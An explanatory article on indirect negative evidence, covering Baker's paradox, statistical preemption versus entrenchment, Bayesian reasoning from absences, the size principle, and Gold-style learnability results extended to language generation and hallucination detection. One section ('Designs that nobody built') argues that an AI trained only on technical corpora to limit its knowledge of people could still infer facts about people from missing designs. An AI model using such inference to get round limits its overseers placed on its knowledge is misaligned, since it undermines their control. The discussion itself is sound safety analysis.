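# Indirect negative evidence: learning from what the data never contain

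## How learners come to know what is not allowed

Indirect negative evidence is information that a learner draws from the absence of something it had reason to expect. The idea comes from research on how children learn their first language. Nearly every sentence children hear is one their language allows, yet they grow up with firm opinions about sentences it doesn't allow, most of which they have never heard. Linguists have argued for decades about where those opinions come from, and one possible source is the absence of such sentences from what children hear.

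Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, introduce the problem with the verbs "boil" and "laugh". English speakers say both "The water is boiling" and "Dad boiled the water". "Break" and "roll" behave the same way, so children can learn a pattern in which the person who caused the event comes before the verb and the thing it happened to comes after. Children also hear "The baby laughed". Applying the pattern to "laugh" gives "Mom laughed the baby", meaning that Mom made the baby laugh, but adults do not say this. Linguists call a sentence pattern paired with a meaning a construction, and the one in this example is the transitive. An overgeneralization occurs when a learner extends a construction to a case where speakers reject it.

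Ambridge (2012), in *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, lists errors that the psycholinguist Melissa Bowerman recorded in children's speech, including "He giggled me", "I'm just gonna fall this on her" and "Don't say me that". One child who wanted a clip earring taken off asked "How do you unsqueeze it?" Children are unlikely to have copied such sentences from adults, so the errors count as evidence that children form general patterns and apply them to new words. Children later stop making these errors, and as adults they judge the sentences to be wrong.

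### Why correction is not enough

The linguist C. L. Baker described the difficulty in 1979, and it is now called Baker's paradox. The usual example is the double-object construction. Speakers accept "John gave the museum the painting" as an alternative to "John gave the painting to the museum", but they reject "John donated the museum the painting" even though they accept "John donated the painting to the museum".

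Suppose a child has wrongly concluded that "donate" works like "give". Every sentence with "donate" that the child hears from then on will fit this conclusion, because the mistaken grammar allows everything the correct one allows, and more. A child who generalizes too much in this way can listen for years without hearing a sentence that shows the mistake, whereas a child who generalizes too little will sooner or later hear one.

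The paradox arises only if children go beyond what they have heard, nobody tells them when they go too far, and the exceptions look arbitrary, as they do with "give" and "donate", which are close in meaning. Most proposed solutions deny one of these conditions. Baker denied the first, suggesting that children are born with a bias against adopting any rule that later listening could not correct. Bowerman (1983), in *How do children avoid constructing an overly general grammar*, compared this view with records of child speech. The errors above are a problem for it, since a child who says "He giggled me" seems to have adopted the kind of rule that the bias should have prevented.

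In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined whether parents teach children what is not allowed by correcting them. They found that mothers did not express more approval of well-formed sentences or more disapproval of ill-formed ones. Explicit correction can also fail. The psychologist David McNeill recorded a child who said "Nobody don't like me" and whose mother told him to say "Nobody likes me". After they had repeated this exchange several times, the child said he understood and then said "Nobody don't likes me".

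Later researchers found subtler feedback than explicit correction. In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, Chouinard and Clark (2003) studied recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults often check what a child meant by saying it back in the conventional form. They did this after errors significantly more often than they repeated sentences without errors, and at similar rates for errors in pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax. The children showed that they noticed by repeating the corrected part, acknowledging it with a "yeah", or objecting when the adult had misunderstood. Ambridge retells a case in which Abe, aged two and a half, said "the plant didn't cried". His father asked whether the plant had cried, and Abe said no. The father then tried "the plant didn't cry", which Abe accepted.

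So children do get some correction, and Ambridge calls the traditional label, the "no-negative-evidence" problem, a misnomer. It is less clear how much reformulations help. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, argued in 1993 that the signal is noisy, and that a child would need feedback on the same sentence some 85 times before giving it up. Adults also can only reformulate errors that children have made. Ambridge points out that speakers reject "The funny clown chuckled Lisa", though "chuckle" is so rare that hardly anybody can have used it wrongly in childhood and heard the right version back. A study that recorded child speech very densely found no errors like "He giggled me". For mistakes this rare, the main question is why children avoid them in the first place.

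### Direct and indirect negative evidence

Direct negative evidence tells or shows a learner that a particular form is wrong. McNeill's mother supplied it, and Abe's father did so more gently. Indirect negative evidence is the absence of a form that the learner had reason to expect. The learner takes this absence as a sign that the form is not allowed, without anyone having to react.

A sentence's absence is informative only if the learner would expect to hear it. A child has probably never heard "Mom laughed the baby" or "Mom vacuumed the trombone". The absence of the trombone sentence is not evidence against it, because few people have had occasion to say it, and a child who did hear it would find it odd but perfectly good English. But mothers make babies laugh every day and people talk about it, so never hearing "Mom laughed the baby" might be evidence that it is not allowed. The next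 section uses probability to work out how much a given absence should change a learner's mind.

Noam Chomsky, the linguist most closely associated with the view that much of grammar is innate, allowed for indirect negative evidence in 1981. In *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lasnik and Lidz (2016) credit him with the idea that a learner could infer something about the grammar from a missing pairing of form and meaning. Their main example shows how limited this concession is. The word "he" can refer to the Turtle in "While he danced, the Ninja Turtle ate pizza", but not in "He ate pizza while the Ninja Turtle danced". A 1985 experiment found that English-speaking children already respect this difference at age three.

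Children could in principle have learned this restriction from an absence, since adults never use the second sentence to mean that the Turtle did both things. But to notice this, a child must work out on each occasion whom the speaker meant by "he", and must already represent sentences as phrases nested inside phrases, because the restriction depends on the nesting and not on which word comes first. Lasnik and Lidz argue that a learner without these abilities could not even begin. An absence can help a learner choose between two grammars only if the learner is already able to formulate them.

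Learning from absence looks more likely in Russian, which has the same restriction as English and a further one on pronouns in clauses that begin with "poka" ("while"). In a 2001 study, Russian three-year-olds knew the shared restriction but not the additional one, and five-year-olds knew both. Since English lacks the "poka" restriction, Russian children must learn it from experience, and Lasnik and Lidz think they may do so through indirect negative evidence. But they note that the age difference could also arise if children hear the relevant sentences more often for one restriction than for the other. Regier and Gahl (2004) built a simple statistical learner that acquired a piece of syntax other researchers had claimed was innate, and it succeeded because it was sensitive to the absence of certain patterns.

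### Preemption and entrenchment

If absences do carry information for a child, which of the sentences the child hears make the absence of "Mom laughed the baby" informative? There are two main answers.

Statistical preemption is learning that a form is not used because another form with nearly the same meaning keeps appearing where it could have been used. The notion started with single words. A child may call pyjamas "sleepers" for a while, but adults keep saying "pyjamas" in just the situations where "sleepers" would have done, and the invented word gives way. With "laugh", the competitor is the construction with "make". Whenever somebody causes somebody else to laugh, speakers say "she made him laugh", and each time they pass up a chance to say "she laughed him". *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) gives a condition that the linguist Adele Goldberg formulated in 2011:

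$$P(\text{construction B} \mid \text{context for construction A},\ v) \gg 0$$

Here *v* is the verb, A is the construction that never appears with it, and B is the competitor. The inequality means that when a speaker uses this verb in a situation that would suit A, the chance of hearing B is well above zero. This alone is too weak to rule out A. "Boil" may well satisfy the inequality too, since people sometimes say "she got the water to boil", but "she boiled the water" is still acceptable because children hear that as well. The learner has to register both that B occurs and that A does not.

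It is also unclear how close in meaning two forms must be for one to preempt the other. Bowerman, whom Ambridge quotes, thought it a stretch to apply preemption to causatives at all. "John stood the baby up" describes John lifting the baby, while "John made the baby stand up" could describe John giving an order. If the forms mean different things, a speaker who chose one was not necessarily avoiding the other. To answer this objection, proponents of preemption have to argue that near-synonymy is enough and specify how close the meanings must be.

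Entrenchment does not require a competing form. The learner concludes that a word is not used in a particular way because the word is frequent in its other uses and never appears in that one. "He laughed", "she is laughing" and "they laughed at me" all count as evidence against a transitive "laugh", since each uses the verb without a direct object. Roughly, the learner infers that such a common verb would have appeared in the transitive by now if it could.

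"She made him laugh" therefore counts as evidence under both accounts, while "he laughed" counts only under entrenchment. More generally, when the competing form contains the same verb, every sentence that preempts also entrenches. Wang and colleagues give counts from the English part of CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers that runs to about 26 million words. "Laugh" occurs there 1,781 times as a verb, and all of these uses count as evidence under entrenchment. Only the 99 in causatives like "made him laugh" also count under preemption.

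The overlap makes the two hard to separate. The standard method is to ask people to rate how acceptable they find sentences such as "Mom laughed the baby", and to see whether the ratings fall as one count or the other rises. But the smaller count is part of the larger, and verbs that are common in general tend to be common in the causative too, so researchers often cannot tell statistically which count explains the ratings. The counts also don't measure what the raters themselves heard as children, which nobody can recover.

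The overlap is only partial, however. "Cry" occurs more than three times as often as "laugh" in the same conversations, but only half as often in the causative (49 times). If the verbs were otherwise alike, "Mom cried the baby" should sound worse than "Mom laughed the baby" according to entrenchment, and better according to preemption. Errors with "un-" allow a cleaner comparison, because the competitors of "unsqueeze" are words like "release" and "loosen". These are not uses of "squeeze", so the two counts have no sentences in common.

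Researchers have disagreed for some forty years about whether preemption or entrenchment is the real mechanism, and *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara and colleagues, 2023) is among the latest papers to support preemption. A third possibility is that neither matters very much. Steven Pinker proposed that children sort verbs into narrow classes by meaning. "Laugh", "giggle" and "chuckle" name half-voluntary expressions of feeling that start inside a person, while the transitive is used for direct physical causation from outside, so verbs in this class are not used in it.

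People who are told that the invented verb "tam" means to laugh in a particular way reject "The funny clown tammed Lisa". Ambridge uses this result to show that correction cannot fully explain how learners know what is not allowed. The result is equally hard to explain by preemption or entrenchment if these work one verb at a time, because people who have just met a verb have had no chance to notice which uses are missing. Either they rely on the verb's meaning, or they apply what they found missing with "laugh" to similar verbs.

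### Designs that nobody built

Indirect negative evidence can come from records other than sentences. A learner needs a large record of what people did and some expectation of what else they could have done. This is relevant to some proposals for safer AI, which would train a system only on science and engineering so that it learns little about people. The system would learn from a technical corpus, a body of records such as code, drawings, standards or reaction data with little or no text about people. Leaving out that text removes most direct statements about people. However, the corpus would still lack the designs that people never built, and those gaps could be evidence about people, because people made the recorded designs for other people to use.

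Suppose a technical corpus contains drawings of a hundred thousand houses, and none of their staircases is steeper than about 45 degrees. A learner that knew some mechanics and the price of floor space would expect steeper ones, since a steep staircase takes up less room and uses less timber, and timber is strong enough to build one. The absence of steep staircases among so many resembles entrenchment. The evidence is more like preemption when a steep flight would have saved a room in a cramped plan, but the architect drew a long one with a turn in it. In both cases the learner has reason to suspect a limit that does not come from the materials.

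It is less clear whether the learner could work out that the limit comes from the people who climb the stairs. As with pronouns, it would already need some way to represent a user with legs of a certain length before it could prefer that explanation to another.

Even a learner that got this far would still have to work out whether people cannot or may not do something (a constraint) or would rather not do it (a preference). Drawings of houses might contain no 60-degree staircases because some people cannot climb them, because building rules forbid them, or because most adults could manage one but would rather not do so several times a day with a basket of laundry. These explanations lead to different predictions. If people cannot climb such a staircase, it will be useless to them however much floor space it saves, whereas a preference may give way if the saving is large enough. Ships have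 very steep stairs because room is scarce. A learner that had drawings of ships as well as houses could infer that at least some people can use steep stairs and will put up with them when space is short, which it could not infer from the houses alone.

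## When an absence counts as evidence

How much a learner should conclude from never seeing a steep staircase, or from never hearing "Mom laughed the baby", depends on how likely either was to turn up if nothing ruled it out. Let H be the hypothesis that English allows a transitive "laugh", and let E be the event that the learner hears one in some stretch of talk. By Bayes' rule, a learner who listens and hears none should revise the odds on H like this:

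$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{no } E)}{P(\neg H \mid \text{no } E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{1 - P(E \mid H)}{1 - P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

If speakers never say what their language rules out, the denominator of the last fraction is 1, and the odds on H are multiplied by 1 − P(E | H). The absence of E therefore counts more heavily against H the more probable E was under H. If that probability was 0.99, the odds fall to a hundredth of their previous value, but if it was 0.01, they fall by only 1%.

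This contradicts the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, repeated in 2002 about the weapons that inspectors had not found in Iraq. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the motto is wrong whenever finding the thing would have been evidence. Suppose bear tracks around a cabin are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has. Then a lack of tracks must be more likely if none has, since in each case the chances of tracks and of no tracks add up to one. The argument applies only if the person was not already certain and went outside to look, because somebody who stays indoors will see no tracks either way. It shows that the person's belief in a visit should fall, but not by how much, and the change may be tiny.

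### Counting the chances

To get the size, let *p* be the probability that an allowed form would appear on any one suitable occasion, and *n* the number of such occasions. If the occasions are independent, the probability that an allowed form never appears is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The approximation holds for small *p*. The product *np* is the number of times the learner should expect to hear the form. If that number is one, the probability of never hearing the form is about 0.37, so its absence is weak evidence. The probability falls to about 0.05 with three expected occurrences and below 0.01 with five.

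The corpus counts from Wang and colleagues can serve as *n*. They found 1,781 uses and 99 causatives for "laugh", and 724 uses and 15 causatives for "smile". Suppose neither verb ever occurs as a transitive. If the transitive were allowed and speakers chose it in 5% of causative contexts, the probability of this absence would be 0.006 for "laugh" and 0.46 for "smile". A learner that counts every use of the verb as an occasion for the transitive needs a different rate. If an allowed transitive made up 1% of all uses, the probabilities would be 0.00000002 and 0.0007. The table adds two more verbs from the same corpus.

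| Verb | Causatives | Chance of no transitive at 5% of causatives | All uses | Chance of no transitive at 1% of all uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laugh | 99 | 0.006 | 1,781 | 0.00000002 |
| cry | 49 | 0.08 | 6,166 | about 10⁻²⁷ |
| sneeze | 31 | 0.20 | 461 | 0.01 |
| smile | 15 | 0.46 | 724 | 0.0007 |

Both rates are assumptions, and the probabilities depend on them. If speakers would use an allowed transitive in half of all causative contexts, even for "smile" the absence would have a probability of only 0.00003. It can be more useful to ask which rates the record makes implausible. Any rate above about 3% would produce ninety-nine causatives without a transitive less than one time in twenty. For "smile" the corresponding limit is about 18%. A learner could estimate the rate from verbs that allow both forms, such as "break", but this assumes that speakers would use "smile" transitively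 as often as "break" if the transitive were allowed.

The two rates also imply different numbers of transitive uses of "laugh". Five per cent of its causative contexts is about five, whereas one per cent of all its uses is about eighteen. Much of the gap between 0.006 and 0.00000002 therefore comes from the choice of rates, and isn't evidence about whether preemption or entrenchment is the better mechanism. Counting causatives casts more doubt on a transitive "sneeze" than on a transitive "smile", while counting all uses does the opposite. The two accounts also disagree about the order of "cry" and "laugh".

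There is a case for counting only causatives, because most people who say "he laughed" are not describing anybody who made him laugh, so they had no occasion to use a transitive. Counting all uses can still work as a rough substitute if causative situations make up a similar share of every verb's uses. In this corpus, however, about 7% of the uses of "sneeze" are causatives, compared with less than 1% of the uses of "cry".

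A child's initial confidence also matters. A child who has heard many verbs alternate as "break" does might begin 90% sure that any new verb will. At the 5% rate, the absences would lower that confidence to about 5% for "laugh" but only to 81% for "smile". Adults reject both transitives, so they must have heard more than this corpus contains, expected a higher rate, or applied what they learned from "laugh" to "smile".

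Real speech violates the formula's assumption that occasions are independent. A caregiver playing a tickling game may say "make her laugh" six times in a minute, and those six repetitions provide less evidence than six separate conversations would. Speakers also make mistakes. If people use a forbidden form at some low rate ε, the factor for the absence becomes ((1−*p*)/(1−ε))ⁿ. This changes little as long as *p* is much larger than ε. When an allowed form would be about as rare as a slip of the tongue, its absence hardly distinguishes between the hypotheses. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* tested the formula's central prediction in two experiments, namely that people should infer more from an absence the less they expected it.

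### The size principle

Sometimes a learner is choosing between a narrow rule and a broad one, and every example fits both. Suppose that somebody picks examples at random from everything the true rule covers. If a rule covers |H| equally likely kinds of example, each kind has a probability of 1/|H|, and *n* examples that all fit the rule have a probability of

$$P(\text{examples} \mid H) = \frac{1}{|H|^n}$$

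According to the size principle, a smaller set that contains all the examples makes them more probable than a larger one does, and its advantage grows with every example. This is the earlier calculation in another form. Suppose the broad rule covers twice as many kinds of example as the narrow one. If the broad rule is correct, each draw has a probability of one half of falling outside the narrow set, so the probability that none do halves with every draw.

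In *Learning the unlearnable* (2004), Regier and Gahl applied the principle to the word "one". In the sentence "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", adults usually take "one" to mean another red ball. A child might instead suppose that "one" stands for "ball" alone. Hearing people use the word for red balls will never refute this, because every red ball is also a ball. In 2003, Jeffrey Lidz, Sandra Waxman and Jennifer Freedman had found that 18-month-olds who heard a sentence about a yellow bottle and "another one" looked longer at a second yellow bottle than at one of a different colour. They had also found almost no sentences in speech to children that would rule out the mistaken reading, and concluded that children must be born with part of the answer.

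The model has four hypotheses. The correct one is that "one" stands for the phrase "red ball". The others all make it stand for "ball", but they differ in grammar: "ball" may be a phrase that happens to consist of one word, a bare noun inside a larger phrase "red ball", or a bare noun in a flat structure where "red ball" is not a unit. Regier and Gahl gave each hypothesis a starting probability of one quarter and assumed that balls come in two colours. The correct hypothesis predicts a red ball every time, so *n* red balls have a probability of 1 under it and of 1/2ⁿ under each of the others. After *n* examples its probability is therefore

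$$P(\text{"red ball"} \mid n \text{ examples}) = \frac{1}{1 + 3/2^n}$$

This gives 0.40 after one example, 0.73 after three and 0.91 after five. More colours make learning faster, because an unbroken run of red balls is then less likely to happen by chance.

Regier and Gahl used recordings of two children, Adam and Nina, to check whether children hear enough examples. Adults used 31 sentences of the relevant form in 164 hours, or one every 5.3 hours, so a child would hear five in about 26.5 hours of talk. The model stores every example perfectly, which no child does, but even a forgetful learner would have months to collect a few dozen.

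The model shows that examples compatible with two hypotheses can still favour one of them, a possibility missing from the argument for innate knowledge. It doesn't show that children learn "one" this way. It also gives the three wrong hypotheses the same probability, about 0.03 each, because they predict the same balls regardless of their grammatical differences. This is a problem when the right answer is more general than "red ball", as in other sentences where adults can use "one" for "ball" alone.

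### When all the data point the wrong way

Pearl and Lidz (2009), in *When Domain-General Learning Fails and When It Succeeds*, objected that Regier and Gahl had given their learner only the helpful sentences. They estimated that a child hears 4,017 uses of this "one" between 14 and 18 months. Only ten would settle the matter on their own, as when Lily has a ball that isn't red and somebody says "Jack wants a red ball. Lily doesn't have one for him." Another 183 are ambiguous, like the sentences Regier and Gahl used, and 19 are ungrammatical. The remaining 3,805 have no adjective, as in "Jack wants a ball. Lily has one for him."

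Pearl and Lidz built a learner that used all of these except the ungrammatical ones. It had to decide whether "one" stands for a phrase or a bare noun and, where a sentence offered two phrases, whether "one" stands for the longer phrase. The probability it gave the adult reading started at 0.25 and ended at 0.26, averaged over 1,000 runs. The size principle caused this failure. Because a phrase can be "ball" or "red ball" but a bare noun can only be "ball", each sentence without an adjective fits the narrower bare-noun hypothesis better, and nearly four thousand such sentences outweighed all the other data. When the learner ignored them, the probability reached 0.994.

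These figures depend on estimates of how large the competing sets are, and Pearl and Lidz chose generous ones. In a sample of speech to one child, 74% of noun phrases had no adjective or other modifier, and the learner used this share as the probability that a phrase would be a lone noun. Other plausible estimates brought the final probability below 0.05. If the share had been 85%, the final probability would have been slightly above one half.

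Pearl and Lidz conclude that children need a filter on what they learn from. They consider this filter specific to language, though it might follow from a general strategy of learning only from sentences whose interpretation is in doubt. A learner could arguably reach the same filter by reasoning more carefully about probability. After "Jack wants a ball", the "one" in the next sentence can only stand for "ball", whichever hypothesis is true. The speaker was not drawing at random from a set that included "red ball", so the missing adjective should not count as evidence. On this view, the learner went wrong by misjudging what the speaker was choosing from.

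*Indirect Evidence and the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Foraker, Regier and colleagues, 2009) examines a different missing pattern. English speakers reject "I'll have a piece of cheese and you can have one of apple", but they accept "I want the ball with stripes and you can have the one with dots". A piece is always a piece of something, and linguists call "of cheese" a complement. A ball need not have stripes, so "with stripes" is a modifier. On the standard analysis, "one" can replace only a phrase, and "ball" counts as a phrase by itself, while "piece" without its complement is a bare noun. A learner who thought "one" replaced bare nouns would expect to hear "one" followed by a complement, but would never hear it.

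Foraker and colleagues gave a Bayesian learner two grammars that differed only in this rule, together with 8,816 noun phrases from what Nina's mother said to her. The learner steadily came to favor the correct grammar. When they repeated the test after deleting either all phrases with "one" or all phrases with complements, the learner could not choose between the grammars, although each deletion removed less than 1% of the data. The absence of a combination is informative only if both of its parts appear in the data, because otherwise no hypothesis predicts the combination.

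The evidence in this sample is weaker than the steady gain may suggest. The sample contains 53 uses of "one" and about 4,000 nouns, 66 of which have complements. If "one" took complements as often as nouns do, the learner should expect to hear about 0.9 cases of "one" with a complement, and the probability of hearing none would be roughly 0.4. For a learner who starts at even odds, hearing none raises the probability of the right grammar to only about 0.7. But the sample is 15% of the recordings. If the rest is similar, the expected number of cases rises to about six, and the probability of the right grammar to over 0.99.

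The learner also needed a good deal of grammar to begin with, including how noun phrases nest and how complements differ from modifiers. Foraker and colleagues acknowledge that they have reduced one learning problem to others. English also has exceptions, such as "Here's a picture of Paul and here's one of Sally", which people do say. None appeared in the sample, so a learner that treated the gap as an absolute ban would have wrongly rejected such sentences.

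### How the examples were selected

Everything so far has relied on a sampling assumption, the learner's belief about how its examples were selected. Suppose that half the mushrooms in a wood are brown and half are white. An expert collects five edible ones at random, and all five are brown. If white mushrooms were edible too, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, so the learner has reason to be wary of white ones. Now suppose that the learner picks five mushrooms without knowing which are edible, all five happen to be brown, and the expert says that they are edible. The learner has the same five examples as before but has learned nothing about white mushrooms, because it would have been equally likely to pick five brown ones whether or not white ones are edible.

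Cognitive scientists call these two cases strong and weak sampling. Under strong sampling, the examples come from inside the true set, and the size principle applies. Under weak sampling, the examples are chosen without regard to the rule, and somebody then labels them. The examples are equally probable under every hypothesis that fits the labels, so the learner can discard hypotheses that conflict with a label but has no reason to prefer the smaller of two that fit.

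Filtering is a separate problem. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. Clean snow is then to be expected whether or not a bear has come, so it is no longer evidence of anything. If the friend covers only some of the tracks, clean snow keeps part of its value. In the formula, let *r* be the probability that an occurrence survives into the record. The probability of finding none becomes

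$$(1 - pr)^n$$

In the "laugh" example, with 99 causative contexts and an assumed rate of 5%, the probability of finding no transitive uses is 0.006. If transcribers had replaced half of all transitive uses with something more standard, that probability would rise to 0.08. If they had replaced four fifths, it would be 0.37, and if they had replaced them all, it would be 1, however long the record was.

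Losing recordings at random does much less damage. If a fire destroys half the tapes regardless of what is on them, *n* falls by about half, and the remaining conversations are as informative as before. Statisticians say that data are missing not at random when the chance of losing an item depends on what the item was, even after accounting for everything still on record. More data cannot fix this, because the record will contain no transitive "laugh" whether the language forbids it or the transcribers always remove it. To tell these apart, the learner needs outside information about the transcribers.

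The philosopher Sanford Goldberg uses the term "epistemic coverage" for what a record must have before anybody can rely on its gaps. *The Epistemology of Absence Based Inference* spells out his notion: for a high proportion of the claims in question, a person who relies on the source has evidence that the claim is true if and only if it is true. A railway timetable covers the trains on its line, so a traveller can conclude from it that no train leaves at 3 a.m. A friend's holiday photographs don't cover the trains she saw in this way, so if no train appears in them, she may still have seen one.

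Most sentences that a language allows, such as one about vacuuming a trombone, never come up in ordinary conversation. It therefore helps to count a form's chances to appear by situation, as preemption does. This replaces the false assumption that speakers draw sentences at random with the weaker one that, when they describe a causative event, they use each available form fairly often. Similarly, if an archive of house plans holds only those an inspector approved, the absence of steep staircases is evidence about the inspector's rules, but perhaps not about what architects or residents would have liked.

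### Gold's theorem

We can also ask what a learner could be sure of achieving without any assumptions about sampling. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold set this up as a game, which *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes in modern terms. A language is a set of strings. An adversary picks one language from a list of candidates that the learner knows, and presents its strings one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions. The adversary must eventually present every string in the language, and no others. After each string, the learner guesses which language the adversary picked. The learner succeeds, or identifies the language in the limit, if all its guesses are right from some point on, though it is never told when it has reached that point.

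Some lists of candidate languages are easy for the learner. Suppose one candidate contains all strings and the other only strings of even length. The learner can guess the even-length language and switch if an odd-length string ever appears. This follows the subset principle, which is to assume the narrowest language that fits the data. It works here, but there is no deadline by which the learner can be certain. The adversary may withhold odd-length strings for as long as it likes, so their absence is not evidence, however long it lasts.

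For other lists of candidates, no learner is guaranteed to succeed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this with sequences of integers. In a simplified version of their proof, the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer *a*, the set of all integers from *a* upwards. The adversary shows 0 and −1 and then counts up through 1, 2, 3. At some point the learner must guess "everything from −1 upwards", because that would be the right answer if the adversary counted upwards forever. As soon as the learner does so, the adversary shows −2 and resumes counting upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −2 upwards". Then it shows −3, and so on. If the game never ends, every integer appears, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner has guessed something narrower infinitely often. A learner that always guessed "all integers" would avoid this problem but fail whenever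 the truth was narrower, and no example would ever correct it, as in Baker's paradox.

Gold showed that identification from positive examples is impossible in general even for the regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of candidate languages allow identification. Each candidate must contain a finite set of telltale strings, and no other candidate containing all of them may be a proper subset of it. "All integers" has no such set, because any finite collection of integers also fits into "everything from *a* upwards" for some low enough *a*. Every finite list of candidates meets the condition. Gold's theorem therefore shows, without implying that children need correction, that those who get none must have some limit on the grammars they consider, or some use for absences that Gold's game excludes.

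Negative examples remove the difficulty. Suppose the adversary presents every possible string, labeled by whether it belongs to the language. The learner can go through its list of candidates and guess the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the right one, and each will eventually conflict with a label. Gold proved that this works for any countable list, finite or infinite, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

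### What probability adds

Gold's adversary can delay any string indefinitely, whereas people do not talk to mislead a learner. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner can acquire a probabilistic grammar, which assigns each sentence a probability, from positive examples alone if they are drawn at random from that grammar. A grammar that allows too much assigns probability to sentences that never occur, which leaves less for those that do, so with enough data the learner will prefer a more restrictive one. The size principle works for the same reason.

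Random examples help only if the learner knows something about their probabilities. Angluin showed in 1988 that if the examples may come from any distribution over the language, randomness does not make any more lists identifiable. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) strengthens her result by showing that, for any list that fails Angluin's test and any learner, some distribution gives the learner at least a one in three chance of making wrong guesses forever. For such lists, no learner can guarantee that its error rate will approach zero, however slowly, as examples accumulate.

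The formula (1−*p*)ⁿ helps to explain why. For a known *p*, a large enough *n* makes the absence as improbable as one likes. If *p* can be arbitrarily small, no *n* is large enough for every case, because an allowed sentence might be too rare for the learner to have seen yet. Angluin also proved that identification becomes possible again if the distribution comes from a family that the learner can compute in advance, because the learner then knows what data to expect from each candidate language.

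In 2007, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi went further by considering an ideal learner that weighs every computable explanation of what it hears and prefers the simpler ones. If a computable process produced the speech, this learner's total expected error in predicting it is finite, and so is the expected amount by which it overgeneralizes. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the result doesn't describe anything a child could do. Still, it shows that positive examples can hold enough information to correct an over-general grammar, if their source is regular enough and the learner hears enough of them.

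### Producing sentences and judging them

Since 2024 computer scientists have returned to Gold's game with language models in mind. Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language, not name it. The learner succeeds if all its output is correct from some point on. They prove that this is possible for every countable list of candidate languages, even against Gold's adversary and without any negative examples.

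Producing new valid examples can be much easier than identifying the language, as in the case of the integers. Any number larger than those already shown belongs to the true language, whichever candidate that is. The learner can therefore keep producing larger numbers without making a mistake or ever finding out where the sequence starts. The general algorithm keeps a shrinking chain of candidate languages that fit the examples, and draws from ones narrow enough to be safe. Similarly, a learner with only the drawings of houses could keep designing acceptable staircases by staying within the angles it had seen. It would need to know the limit only if someone asked it about a steeper staircase.

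The drawback is that the learner may end up using only a small part of the language. Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a generator could avoid errors and still be able to produce every unseen string of the language, an ability they call breadth. They prove that a generator that builds its text piece by piece, as current language models do, cannot do both for lists that fail Angluin's test. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later removed the restriction to such generators, using a slightly different condition on the lists. When negative examples are also available, a generator can achieve breadth without errors for every countable list.

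Partial coverage is easier to get. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm whose output eventually includes at least about an eighth of the target language, measured along a fixed ordering of its strings. They later raised the share to one half and showed that no algorithm can guarantee more, according to *Flood and Harvest* (2026). *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) ranks the tasks from easiest to hardest as plain generation, dense generation, and identification. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the demand for correctness by letting the generator make errors forever at a limited rate, and finds that each increase in the permitted rate makes it possible to generate from more collections of languages.

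In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) analysed a task that is closer to knowing what is not allowed. They treat the set of all true statements as the "language", and anything else a model produces is a hallucination. A detector sees true statements one after another, can check whether the model would produce any given statement, and must eventually decide whether the model ever produces a false one. They prove that a detector can do this from true statements alone exactly when the list of candidate languages allows identification.

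In the simple direction of the proof, a learner that can identify the true set can compare the model's output with it. For the other direction, suppose the learner has a working detector and runs it on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. The detector will eventually flag any candidate that is too broad, since it contains false statements, and any candidate that leaves out something true will eventually conflict with an example. The learner guesses the first candidate on its list that has passed both tests so far, and this guess is eventually correct. Detection therefore cannot be easier than identification, which is impossible for most lists.

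Labelled false statements make the task almost trivial. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false, and reports a hallucination if it finds one. This works for every countable list, and Karbasi and colleagues take it as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. But the theorem assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label. They leave open how many labels a practical detector would need and whether it could cope with wrong ones. *Flood and Harvest* lists a 2026 result that a finite amount of feedback does not expand what a learner can achieve in the limit, but an unlimited amount does.

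These theorems establish a need for negative examples only when the learner has no information about how its positive examples were selected. Karbasi and colleagues say their results also hold for random examples, but that is the setting of Angluin's negative result, in which any true statement can be arbitrarily rare. A detector with more information about its source can do better. For example, given a list of a country's prime ministers and the information that the list is complete, it can flag an invented one without ever having seen a false name, because a real prime minister would be on the list.

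## Ratings of real sentences and counts in real corpora

Psychologists have tested entrenchment and preemption by comparing people's ratings of sentences such as "Daddy giggled the baby" with counts from a corpus. Entrenchment predicts lower ratings the more often the verb occurs overall, while preemption predicts lower ratings the more often it occurs in the nearest paraphrase, here "Daddy made the baby giggle".

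### A test across several constructions

In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015), Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues tested both predictions with 72 people in each of three age groups (5–6, 9–10 and 18–22). Participants watched short cartoons and rated a sentence describing each one on a five-point scale of faces from sad to happy. For the children, the experimenters used a talking toy dog that was supposedly learning English and sometimes made mistakes.

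Most earlier studies had each looked at one pair of constructions, but this one covered eight kinds of error, including "Bart carried Lisa the box", "Lisa filled paper into the box" and "An hour was lasted by the film". Most of the verbs came in pairs with similar meanings, one common and one rarer, such as "laugh" and "giggle". The counts came from 200 million words of British television subtitles. Two of the researchers sorted up to 100 sentences for each verb by hand, then scaled up the results to estimate how often each verb occurred in each construction.

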